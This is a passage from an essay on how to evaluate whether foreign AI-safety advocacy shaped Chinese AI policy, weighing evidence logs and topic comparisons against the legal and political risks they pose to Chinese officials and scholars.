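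The same check could harm the Chinese counterparts it was meant to protect. Sending a draft standard to a foreign reviewer may break Chinese law even if the reviewer never publishes it, and Congress could subpoena a file held in the United States. Asking an official for permission creates another record, and a scholar who depends on the organisation for invitations may not feel free to refuse. The safest reviewer would read only the organisation's own papers, with names removed, keep no copies and contact nobody in China. These limits would weaken the verdict, but without them the official would bear most of the risk for evidence that mainly benefits the organisation and its funders.

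A log that included failed attempts would provide the missing total against which to compare successes. Staff would enter each proposal when they began to promote it, with the policy they hoped to change and a date for judging the outcome. Organisations could still leave out embarrassing failures or split one success into several, and they would have more reason to do so if funders punished failure. Teles and Schmitt suggest that funders spread their money over many uncertain projects and judge the whole set over a long period. Organisations would then risk less by keeping an honest log.

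Such a log could become a list of the officials an organisation had tried to persuade. Police who seized it would learn about failed contacts as well as successful ones. Entries should therefore describe ideas and types of document, not people or meetings. Even totals need care in a small field, because if an organisation reported three approaches to one regulator in a month, staff there might work out whom it had met.

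Evaluators can also compare topics that organisations promoted with similar topics that nobody promoted. Suppose a framework covers ten AI risks that safety organisations had promoted and ten that they had not, and the next version says more about six of the promoted risks and five of the others. The promoted risks gained coverage only slightly more often, so most of the growth probably had other causes. The comparison is most useful if the evaluator chooses the topics before the new version appears.

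However, advocates tend to choose topics that are already attracting attention, which would make them look more effective than they are. Companies and ministries may also have lobbied privately on topics where no lobbying is visible. With only twenty topics, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

The comparison needs only public documents, so it is the least dangerous of these methods for people in China. But if an evaluator publishes a list of topics "promoted by foreign organisations", Chinese scholars who have worked on those topics for years could come under suspicion, including some who have never met a foreign advocate. Evaluators can reduce that risk by publishing the overall result without the list, though other researchers could not then check how the evaluators sorted the topics.
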